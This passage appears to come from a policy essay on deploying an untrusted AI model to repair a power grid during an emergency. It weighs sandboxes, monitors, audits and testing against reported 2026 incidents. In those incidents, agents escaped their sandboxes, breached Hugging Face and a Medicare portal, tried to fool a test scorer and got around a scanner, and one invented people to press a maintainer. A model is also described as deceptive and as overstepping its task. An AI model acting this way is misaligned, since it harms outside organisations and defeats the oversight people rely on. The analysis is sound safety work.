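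With the highest level of access, the model can change live equipment. It could install repairs at hundreds of sites as fast as the attack spreads. It could also open breakers, switch off the systems that protect equipment from overload, or lock the engineers out. An engineer can close an open breaker in minutes, but replacing a wrecked transformer may take months, and deaths in a hospital that lost power are irreversible. Stix and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying AI in such a setting first study how a failure could cascade through connected systems, partly by having people simulate attacks.

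The decision rule gives a rough idea of where to stop. The dollar figures in the table are invented and in millions, and the chance of a harmful attempt that the safeguards miss is still 2%, as before.

| Level of access | Remaining benefit | Damage if an attempt succeeds | Expected damage | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing copied logs | 150 | 500 | 10 | 140 |
| Proposing patches | 600 | 15,000 | 300 | 300 |
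| Testing patches on a replica | 800 | 20,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Changing live equipment | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |

Moving from the replica to live equipment adds 200 of benefit and 1,600 of expected damage. That step would be worth taking only if the chance of an undetected harmful attempt were below 200 ÷ 80,000, or one in 400. This comparison favors the model because it assumes that people miss no more harmful actions on the live grid, where commands take effect in seconds, than on a replica.

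Most of those 200 may also be available without live access. Once engineers have approved a patch, ordinary software can install it at hundreds of sites, and that software has no aims of its own and does the same thing every time. The model itself would still be needed only for decisions that must be made faster than a person can follow. Nobody can check those decisions in time, so the operators should be very reluctant to give the model live access beyond the replica.

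### The Hugging Face breach

All of these measures depend on a working sandbox. In the summer of 2026, several of the organisations that know most about advanced AI discovered that their sandboxes had failed, or that they had themselves left a way out of them.

The breach of Hugging Face in July began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Because the agents needed to install software packages, OpenAI let them use a shared internal service that fetched packages from the internet, and containment failed at that service.

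The service had failed before. Agents in training runs were leaving each other notes on it in mid-May and had used it to reach the internet by May 26. On June 26, agents under test gained administrator access to it. They overloaded it, and it went down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, closed the route to administrator access, revoked the credential that many agents had shared, and resumed cyber tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had found another way to the internet through the same service.

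Between July 10 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also had administrator-level control of a connected group of machines. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, but after the agents were stopped, it still had to remove 22 administrator accounts they had created in its systems and begin rebuilding a whole cluster of computers.

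OpenAI had also intended to isolate the agents from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The counts are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their findings, but they write that they disclosed any important redactions.

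The agents wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the answers they needed but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. This suggests that giving a model a modest task may not keep its actions modest.

I think the most useful detail for the grid's operators is how OpenAI's response changed between July 5 and July 20. On July 5 it repaired the service and kept the connection. On July 20 it blocked the sandboxes' access to the service, and then removed the service from that environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the signals that OpenAI missed, but even a team that had understood them would have been tempted by the first repair, because it let the work continue. Operators would be under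 far more pressure during a blackout to make a quick repair and keep working.

### An open connection that nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, starting in April. A partner, Irregular, supplied the test environments. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did.

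In four of the runs, the models broke into the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Anthropic got in touch with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

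The boundary that everyone relied on in these incidents did not exist, so the models had none to break through. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic as the models' developer, but it fits most of the evidence, since the models had instructions to break into systems and false information about where they were. It fits less well with the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

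The same mistake could easily happen on the grid. If an engineer leaves the replica connected to the live network and tells the model that everything it can see is a copy, even a model with no bad aims could shut down a real control centre while testing a repair. Before the model gets access, operators should test from inside the sandbox that the live network can't be reached, rather than rely on a network diagram.

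*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also includes Meta among the companies whose agents hacked their way onto the open internet that summer.

### Internet access by choice

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its sandboxes internet access so that agents could download tools and the test would resemble what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

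In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The activity ran from July 25 to July 28, when a security alert led staff to the agent's work. They stopped every run within an hour. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI.

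Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this doesn't confirm the grid example's invented 8% chance of a harmful attempt. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none were among the 44 with the other five models. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The figures suggest that two advanced models can behave very differently in the same setting, so a good record for one is weak evidence about another.

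AISI stresses that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox into its internal systems. This is only partly reassuring, because agents that already had internet access had less reason to try. AISI gave its agents this very broad access for a narrow purpose and relied on their training to keep them within it. It did not explicitly tell them to leave real people alone. AISI now plans to require its staff to justify internet access each time, and to build finer network controls into these tests.

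The case of the agent that invented people to win over a maintainer is also relevant when humans carry out the model's work. The person who installs patches on the grid is part of the barrier between the model and the grid, and a model can try to persuade that person just as it can look for a flaw in software. Engineers should therefore be able to judge a patch from the code and the test results, without relying on the model's account of why it is urgent.

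### How far the tests resemble a government deployment

There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to a deployment that a government has prepared properly. The agents had been told to break into computers, so a harmful action was often a small step from their assigned task. The testers had also turned off safeguards that a deployed model would normally have. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their usual safeguards would have caught or blocked much of the behaviour, but no independent test has settled either claim.

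Many of the tasks were also unusually hard to complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that made the intended task look impossible, though others misbehaved when they had everything they needed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with far more time to reason than the models its customers use. A grid operator could run five copies of a model, set a time limit and tell them to report back when they are stuck.

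Other differences make an emergency more dangerous than the tests. Repairing control software under attack is close to hacking, because the model has to understand how a flaw could be exploited before fixing it. The operators would also be configuring the sandbox in a hurry, beside a real power grid with old equipment and undocumented connections, whereas the testers mostly worked in environments that they or their partners had built.

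Reported cases also come from organisations that looked for them, so they can't be used to estimate how often sandboxes fail elsewhere. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500, but that figure combines thousands of routine tests with a few in which a model came across an open connection and had a reason to use it. Operators would do better to ask whether they would make any of the same mistakes, since shared services with a route outside, misunderstandings with contractors and convenient internet connections are all common in organisations.

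### Known controls and how people apply them

Many security professionals think the alarm about these incidents has gone too far. Johnson interviewed several who regard the agents as a real threat but one that established methods can largely control. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends monitoring agents, constraining their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. He accepts that this sacrifices some capability and speed, and calls that a familiar trade-off. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that there is "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need computers found almost only in data centres.

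Tait's argument is a good one for the shutdown plan, because people can turn off the grid model if it can run only in a few places. But an agent can do damage without copying itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while their model stayed on OpenAI's computers.

Hartman's view fits the incidents fairly well. Least privilege would have kept AISI's agents off most of the internet, and simply checking the connection would have revealed Anthropic's problem. The Hugging Face case is harder, because the agents found flaws in the package service that its maker didn't know about. Engineers can't patch a flaw they don't know about, but they can assume every service has one and work out what the model could reach by exploiting it. OpenAI's sandboxes could reach a service that had internet access, so one flaw in that service was enough to connect the sandboxes to the internet.

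OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls. It now requires its riskiest workloads to run behind two separate layers of network isolation, and it is isolating or replacing the services those workloads depend on. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) had recommended stacking safeguards in this way for models that companies use internally, along with limits on who may use them. Stacking helps most when the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but they may fail together one time in ten if they all depend on the same package service or administrator password.

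So the experts are probably right that most of the necessary controls already exist. But the incidents cast doubt on whether people will apply them correctly, since OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had specialists, time and no blackout to deal with. Grid operators also have no agreed standard to copy. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), experts at the security advisory firm IANS complain that OpenAI's account leaves open which controls the industry should adopt.

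The operators could do much of this work before any emergency, because they can build and test a sandbox without running the untrusted model. They could set up the replica, list every service it can reach, and have engineers and a vetted model try to get out. OpenAI is developing regular tests of this kind for its own research systems. A stronger model might still find a route that the vetted one missed, but the operators would at least have found open connections and practised the shutdown before an emergency.

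## Monitoring and auditing what the model does

Even a working sandbox must leave the grid model the abilities its job requires. The model can therefore still conceal a compromised control centre or write a patch with a new flaw, and engineers can't restrict its access enough to prevent this without stopping the work. Someone has to check what it does. In the decision rule, checking mainly lowers m, the chance that the safeguards miss a harmful attempt. It can also lower D if people catch an attempt early enough to cut it short.

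### Before, during or after an action

The operators can hold an action until someone approves it, let it go ahead while a monitor watches and can raise an alarm, or audit the records later. The choice depends mostly on whether they could undo the action.

Operators should check an action beforehand if they couldn't undo it afterward. Examples include sending a file out of the sandbox, deleting the only copy of a log, and changing the settings that protect a transformer from overload. Waiting for approval slows the model down, sometimes badly, but an alarm even a minute after any of these actions would be too late.

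An alarm is enough when people can reverse an action faster than the harm grows. If the model wrecks the replica of the control network, engineers can rebuild it, so there is little point in making the model wait for permission before every test. But many actions are reversible only for a while. Engineers can easily remove a bad patch ten minutes after installing it at one site, but it may be harder to remove a week later because other repairs depend on it.

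An audit can find patterns that nobody would notice in a single action, such as the same weakness in all the model's patches for one manufacturer's circuit breakers. Engineers could then replace those patches and stop using the model for that job, which prevents further harm of the same kind. However, if the model leaked a list of unrepaired flaws on the first night, finding the leak in an audit on the third night can't reverse it. The operators can only repair the listed flaws first, since attackers may already have the list.

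### Who checks what

In trusted monitoring, the vetted model could read each of the untrusted model's actions, along with the task engineers set and the result. It would let ordinary actions through and send suspicious ones to an engineer. Some actions, such as the irreversible ones above, would go to an engineer even if they looked harmless. The vetted model can check actions even though it is slow at finding flaws, because judging a finished patch is often easier than writing one. It could also read the reasoning the untrusted model writes as it works, though this helps less if the reasoning is incomplete or hard to follow.

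OpenAI monitors its own coding agents roughly this way. IT Brief UK reports that in five months the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by staff testing it. No real session triggered the highest level of alert. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported as a problem.

About 1,000 alerts in five months is roughly seven a day, which a small team can read carefully. The grid's operators would know much less about their model and would want a more sensitive monitor, so they should expect far more alerts. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures how much its monitor missed, because employees could have overlooked the same things. IT Brief Australia also reports that one of the exercises OpenAI used was, in several respects, easier for the monitor than real deployments.

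### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the grid model takes 2,000 actions an hour and the vetted model flags 2% of them. Engineers then have 40 actions an hour to review. If each review takes six minutes, this requires four engineers working full-time. If the operators run enough copies to take ten times as many actions, they need 40 engineers.

These numbers are invented, but the real staffing problem could easily be worse. Covering the whole day in eight-hour shifts would take 12 people in the smaller case and 120 in the larger one. All of them would have to understand control software well enough to judge a patch, and during an attack the same people would also be needed to install repairs on the grid.

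Four engineers are also enough only if the alarms arrive evenly. If 80 arrive in one hour, 40 are still waiting when it ends. Another 40 arrive every hour after that, which is all four engineers can handle, so they never clear the backlog. A fifth engineer would clear it in four hours. Until it is cleared, holding the flagged actions for review delays the repairs, while letting them proceed means that engineers review some of them only after they have happened.

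The operators could make the monitor less sensitive, but then it would miss more. They could also tell reviewers to spend three minutes on each action instead of six, but tired, hurried people make more mistakes. It would be better to work out how many qualified reviewers are available and run only as many copies of the model as they can check. This loses some of the model's speed, and the operators should include that loss in c before they decide whether to deploy.

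The other 1,960 actions each hour go through with only the vetted model's approval. If a fifth reviewer reads ten of these at random every hour, and only one of the 1,960 is harmful, the reviewer has a 1 in 196 chance of seeing it. Random reading is therefore a poor way to catch a rare attempt, but it is better at revealing that the monitor is failing badly. If 1% of the actions the monitor passes are harmful, a reviewer who reads 240 of them in a day and can recognise the harm has about a 91% chance of finding at least one.

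### When checkers share a weakness

Suppose the monitoring catches each harmful action with probability 0.9, and the model attempts five. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one gets through. A monitor that seems reliable for a single action is therefore much less likely to catch every harmful action over a long deployment. This matters most if any one of the five could do permanent damage.

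But the five catches probably aren't independent. Suppose the model uses the same trick each time, and the monitor has a 90% chance of recognising it. The monitor then catches either all five actions or none. The chance of catching all five is higher than if the catches were independent, at 90% instead of 59%, but the chance of missing all five rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The second change matters more to the grid's operators, because a single catch would give them a reason to shut the model down, but if they catch nothing they will keep trusting it.

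The same problem limits the value of adding more checkers, as it does with stacking barriers around a sandbox. Two models from the same developer may have learned from similar data. An engineer who reads the vetted model's summary before looking at a patch may start with that model's mistake. Using another copy of the untrusted model as a checker would be especially risky. The copy might understand the patches best, but if the original is misaligned, the copy probably is too.

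OpenAI discovered a shared mistake of this kind in September 2026, after an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, the company had sometimes assumed that the agent's attempt to reach an outside service had also failed. Requests had in fact left the sandbox. Adding reviewers who made the same assumption would not have helped.

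The operators should therefore look for checkers that are likely to fail in different ways. They could combine a vetted model from another developer, an ordinary program that blocks any connection not on a fixed list, and an engineer who reads the patch before seeing the model's rating. This combination makes a shared blind spot less likely, but it still doesn't justify multiplying the checkers' miss rates together.

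### From an alarm to a stop

An alarm protects the grid only if someone acts on it. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent contacted an outside chatbot, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Mediafax. According to Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, the run should have stopped automatically but did not, so someone had to stop it manually.

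The agent did little in that time, sending the chatbot at least 20 questions, including one about the capital of France. But the hypothetical grid model would take about 5,000 actions in two and a half hours, and faster detection would have shortened that period by only a few minutes.

The engineer on duty should be able to stop the model without asking anyone. If a serious alarm goes unanswered for a few minutes, the model should stop automatically, and the operators should test that it does. Restarting it should be harder than stopping it, for example by requiring approval from someone who is not responsible for the repairs. Stopping every copy at each of 40 alarms an hour would make the model useless, so for most alarms, holding the flagged action is enough. Stopping every copy makes sense for attempts to leave the sandbox, change the records or interfere with the monitor.

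### A model that OpenAI paused and brought back

OpenAI continued to use a model under added oversight after finding that it got around restrictions, which is perhaps the closest parallel to an emergency deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had begun limited, monitored internal use when the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not captured.

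In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions asked participants to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no obvious damage, but it was irreversible within hours.

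In another case, an automated scanner blocked the model, which then found a way to continue that the scanner did not recognise. The model wrote in its comments that it was getting round the scanner, so anyone reading them would have known. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the whole sequence. On the grid, for example, one patch might reduce the number of events that a control centre records, and another might reopen an old maintenance account. Either could be reasonable, but together they would let someone in without leaving much of a trace.

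OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and made its work easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as the model takes them. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This safeguard would be weaker on the grid, where an engineer desperate to finish a repair might dismiss a real alarm.

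To test the monitoring, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI considered the ones they missed low in severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, without a good reason, the model connected to other live machines under its user's control and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees.

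A research company can tolerate such mistakes, but the same command on a computer that balances a power grid could black out a city. Severity depends on where the model is working, so the grid's operators would need their own severity scale. A monitor that misses only minor problems at OpenAI might miss serious ones on the grid.

After the test, OpenAI restored limited access. The episode shows that a developer can catch a model's misbehaviour in limited use, stop the model and resume using it under closer supervision. But OpenAI could do without the model while it built the new safeguards. It also retrained the model before bringing it back, so the model's later good behaviour is weak evidence that monitoring alone would be enough.

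Almost everything known about the result comes from OpenAI, which cites no outside check. OpenAI does not report how many situations it recreated, what share of unwanted actions the monitor still missed, or how many false alarms there were. It also says the recreated runs would not always lead to the same misbehaviour, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing its report on July 20, 2026. One of its agents had broken into an Australian government website a month before publication, and the company did not find out until August. The new monitoring may not have covered that agent, but the timing shows that a company can observe no serious problem while its own records contain evidence of one.

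### The Medicare breach

The agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to an older portal with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament. On June 18 US time (early June 19 in Australia), the agent got into the portal, retrieved public and non-public data, and created a small test file on the server.

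The damage seems to have been minor, because the portal held aggregated statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Still, the agent had continued after the portal plainly refused it permission. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent met blocks and found a way around them. He also wanted to know why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

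OpenAI found the access on August 11, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), 54 days after it happened. It was reviewing past activity at the time, partly because of the Hugging Face breach, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. Without that much more conspicuous incident, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the access.

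OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the government. On September 10 it emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, takes security tips from the public. Staff check the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and reported it to the national cybersecurity centre that day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

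Better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew, but it would not have shortened the month of silence that followed or moved the message through the government faster. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report sooner. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

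OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. He said it now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He credited this monitoring with enabling OpenAI to tell New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. That would be a large improvement, although it rests on his testimony. A 48-hour delay would still be too long for the grid, where the invented model would take 96,000 actions in that time.

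### US government websites

On September 25, the day after Albanese announced the Medicare breach, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no access to SEC accounts or non-public SEC information, and no changes to SEC systems.

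These cases were less serious than the Medicare breach, but an agent had used Census Bureau login details left exposed online. OpenAI accepted that the agent should not have done so, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. Because the data was public, monitoring only for stolen secrets or damaged servers might have missed the incident. If an untrusted model uses a password that nobody gave it, that is an important warning even if the result is harmless.

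Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, helped uncover this activity. It reported that an agent apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI was still investigating that case, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at other agencies, including the Justice Department, but could not establish whose agents were responsible for all of it.

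Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI had told the agencies "in recent weeks" about incidents from the summer. Chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was handling the most severe ones first. This order is sensible, but the developer has to judge severity itself, and a website's owner may know that an apparently dull file is sensitive or that the same password opens something else.

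### Records, owners and deadlines

Before the model takes its first action, the grid's operators should decide what to record. For each action, they need the time, the copy of the model that took it, the credential it used, the exact command, the result, the vetted model's rating and the decision of any engineer who reviewed it. Equipment outside the sandbox also needs to record all traffic crossing the sandbox boundary. If the model ever reaches another organisation's system, the operators can then compare records with that organisation to establish whose agent it was. The model must not be able to change or delete any of these records, and the operators must protect them as carefully as the sandbox, because the records will contain details of the grid's flaws.

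Harmful activity can go unnoticed even when it is recorded. OpenAI had evidence of the Medicare access for almost eight weeks before anyone noticed it. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company is now searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for unrequested activity on outside systems. The company expects the search to take months and has already notified more than 100 organisations. The grid model's 2,000 actions an hour would produce only 48,000 records a day. A vetted model could reread all of them every night, looking for patterns across copies and shifts. Engineers could examine its findings in the morning, which could let them stop a harmful practice after a day.

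The operators should also name one engineer on each shift who receives alarms and can stop the model, and a deputy who takes over if that engineer doesn't respond. The developer should name someone who can stop the model from its side, and the government should name an official who can order a stop. None of them should need permission from the others, because stopping the model too late could do much more harm than losing some repair time to an unnecessary stop.

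Everyone involved also has to agree on what they will report, to whom and how quickly. In 2026 there was no common practice they could adopt. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI published its own framework, with six examples, on September 16, according to Playtech's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au accesat site-uri ale guvernului american*.

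Australia plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would make reporting compulsory. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, compiled from other news reports, describes a recommendation for fixed deadlines and some protection from penalties for companies that report on time. The protection is a good idea, because a company that expects punishment for every report has a reason to keep investigating until it is certain before it reports. But the length of the deadline was still unclear in November 2026, and an emergency could happen before the law takes effect.

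The operators could write the duty into their agreement with the developer instead. Any contact with a system outside the sandbox should lead to a phone call within the hour, to a number staffed day and night. Lesser breaches, such as using the wrong credential inside the sandbox, could go into a daily report. The deadline should run from the first reasonable suspicion, because confirming a breach can take days, as it did at Services Australia. The operators should also warn the owner of any system the model may have reached. Some warnings will be false, but an early one lets the owner preserve records and close the flaw before anyone else uses it.

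Finally, the developer should not control the audit. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face breach, and the review covered only about the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. An auditor for the grid should receive a copy of the records as the model works, starting with the first hour, so that the developer can't later decide which days the audit covers.

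## What time pressure does to testing and human review

Sandboxes, monitors and audits all take time to prepare and skilled people to run, and an emergency leaves the grid's operators short of both. They will test the new model less, build its sandbox in a hurry, and ask tired engineers to judge its patches quickly. Researchers have studied hurried judgement in controlled experiments, but the evidence on hurried testing comes mostly from real cases, including one in September 2026 in which a developer decided not to release a model after running its tests.

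### What testers can learn in hours, days and weeks

The new grid model needs three more weeks of safety tests, but some of those tests are much quicker than others. Their length depends on the model and on how many people and computers the testers have, so any timetable is rough.

In a few hours, testers can run existing automated tests. They could give the model old versions of the control software, containing flaws that engineers have since fixed, and count how many it finds. Giving the vetted model the same test would show whether the new one is any better at this job. Testers can also tell the new model to leave a certain file alone and check whether it does. If it fails this simple test, the operators can reject it without spending time on further testing.

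In a few days, testers can watch the model do something close to its real work. They can have it write patches and try them on the replica of the control network, then compare what it did with what it reported. Specialists can try to provoke bad behaviour, for example by giving the model a repair it can't finish within its permissions, or by leaving a password where it will find it.

Other work takes weeks because people have to learn something along the way. If testers see an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, they have to work out what caused it, design a test for it, change the model or its safeguards, and test again. Outside evaluators also need time to build their own tests. The AI Security Institute, for example, spent five months preparing Zero Energy.

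Behaviour that appears only after days of continuous work takes days to observe, and more computers don't shorten the wait. With 500 computers, testers can run 500 one-hour trials in an hour, but they still have to wait until the fifth day of a task to see what the model does then. The model that OpenAI paused and brought back was built for very long tasks, and it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed.

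A short test is also much better at finding large problems than small ones. Suppose testers want to know whether the new model breaks its instructions more often than its predecessor. If the true rates are 29% and 6%, 40 to 50 independent runs of each model give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates are 4% and 2%, testers need about 1,140 runs of each for the same chance. With only 50 runs of each, they should expect two violations from the new model and one from the old, which is too few to show which model breaks its instructions more often. But if those violations are harmful attempts, p in the decision rule is still twice as high for the new model, and so is the expected damage.

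Nor do hundreds of clean runs settle the matter, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### What OpenAI's tests found in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back for instructions.

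According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. But it would carry on without asking permission and sometimes try to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

If the grid's operators had tried this model for an afternoon, they might well have been impressed. They would have seen it finish repairs that older models abandoned, and in a blackout they would have had little reason to ask how. A better demonstration would have made it harder to argue for more tests.

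Both failings that OpenAI found would weaken particular safeguards. If a model goes beyond its authorised task, operators can't rely on permissions that work only when the model obeys them. If it misreports its actions, an engineer who judges a patch from the model's summary may approve something different from what the summary describes. Operators who had skipped the tests could easily have chosen safeguards that depended on this model staying within its task or reporting its actions accurately.

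The test results would be useful even to officials who had decided to deploy the model whatever the tests showed. They could block forbidden actions with software instead of relying on instructions to the model, and compare every report from the model with an independent log. These measures would focus effort on the model's known weaknesses, though they would not make it trustworthy.

However, the case doesn't show that a two-day test would have been enough. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the report did not name them. The press accounts also don't give the size of the decline or the length of the tests. Testers might have found a large decline in an afternoon but could have needed weeks to confirm a small one.

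OpenAI was also deciding whether to sell the model to the public, and Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for that. A model that falls short of that bar might still be acceptable in a sealed sandbox with a few engineers watching. This is a reasonable argument for using a shelved model in an emergency, but only if the sandbox and the engineers are as good as the officials think.

A model can pass a pre-release review despite misbehaving in tests. The AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations of cybersecurity work before its public release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it completed an unauthorised attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5, which testers ran fewer times, never did. In some runs GPT-6 Astra carried on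 after testers had told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Sometimes it concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and without real systems, so the figures don't give the rate for a model in ordinary use. But they suggest that a new version can behave much worse than an older one from the same developer.

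### Setting up in a hurry

Even if the model has passed every test, engineers can make mistakes when they install it. Suppose that building the sandbox takes 20 separate steps, such as removing passwords from the logs, creating credentials that expire and closing each route to the live network. If engineers get each step right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they have an 82% chance of completing all 20 correctly. If haste lowers that rate to 95% per step, the chance falls to 36%.

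A second engineer who checked each step and caught four in five mistakes would bring the chance back to 82%. These numbers are invented, but a hurried team could easily drop the second check because the sandbox appears to work just as well without it.

The most dangerous mistakes are hard to notice because a model with too much access still works well. A team under pressure will fix whatever is stopping the work, so the model's access is likely to grow over several nights. Anthropic and its contractor unknowingly left an internet connection open in their tests, even without the pressure of a blackout.

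A short program written in advance can check from inside the sandbox that every forbidden connection and command fails. The operators should rerun it after every change to the sandbox, including small changes that an engineer makes late at night to unblock a repair.

Giving the model abilities in stages also helps. It can start with copied logs, which need only the simplest sandbox, while engineers finish and check the replica. This way, the model provides some benefit on the first day, before the whole arrangement is built.

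### Judging a machine's advice against the clock

The engineers who review the grid model's patches will usually see a rating from the vetted model, and perhaps an explanation from the untrusted one. They may accept this advice too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Time pressure could make it worse, since an engineer who has no time to check a patch may rely on the rating instead.

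Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the US public to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and answered. They then saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their answer. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

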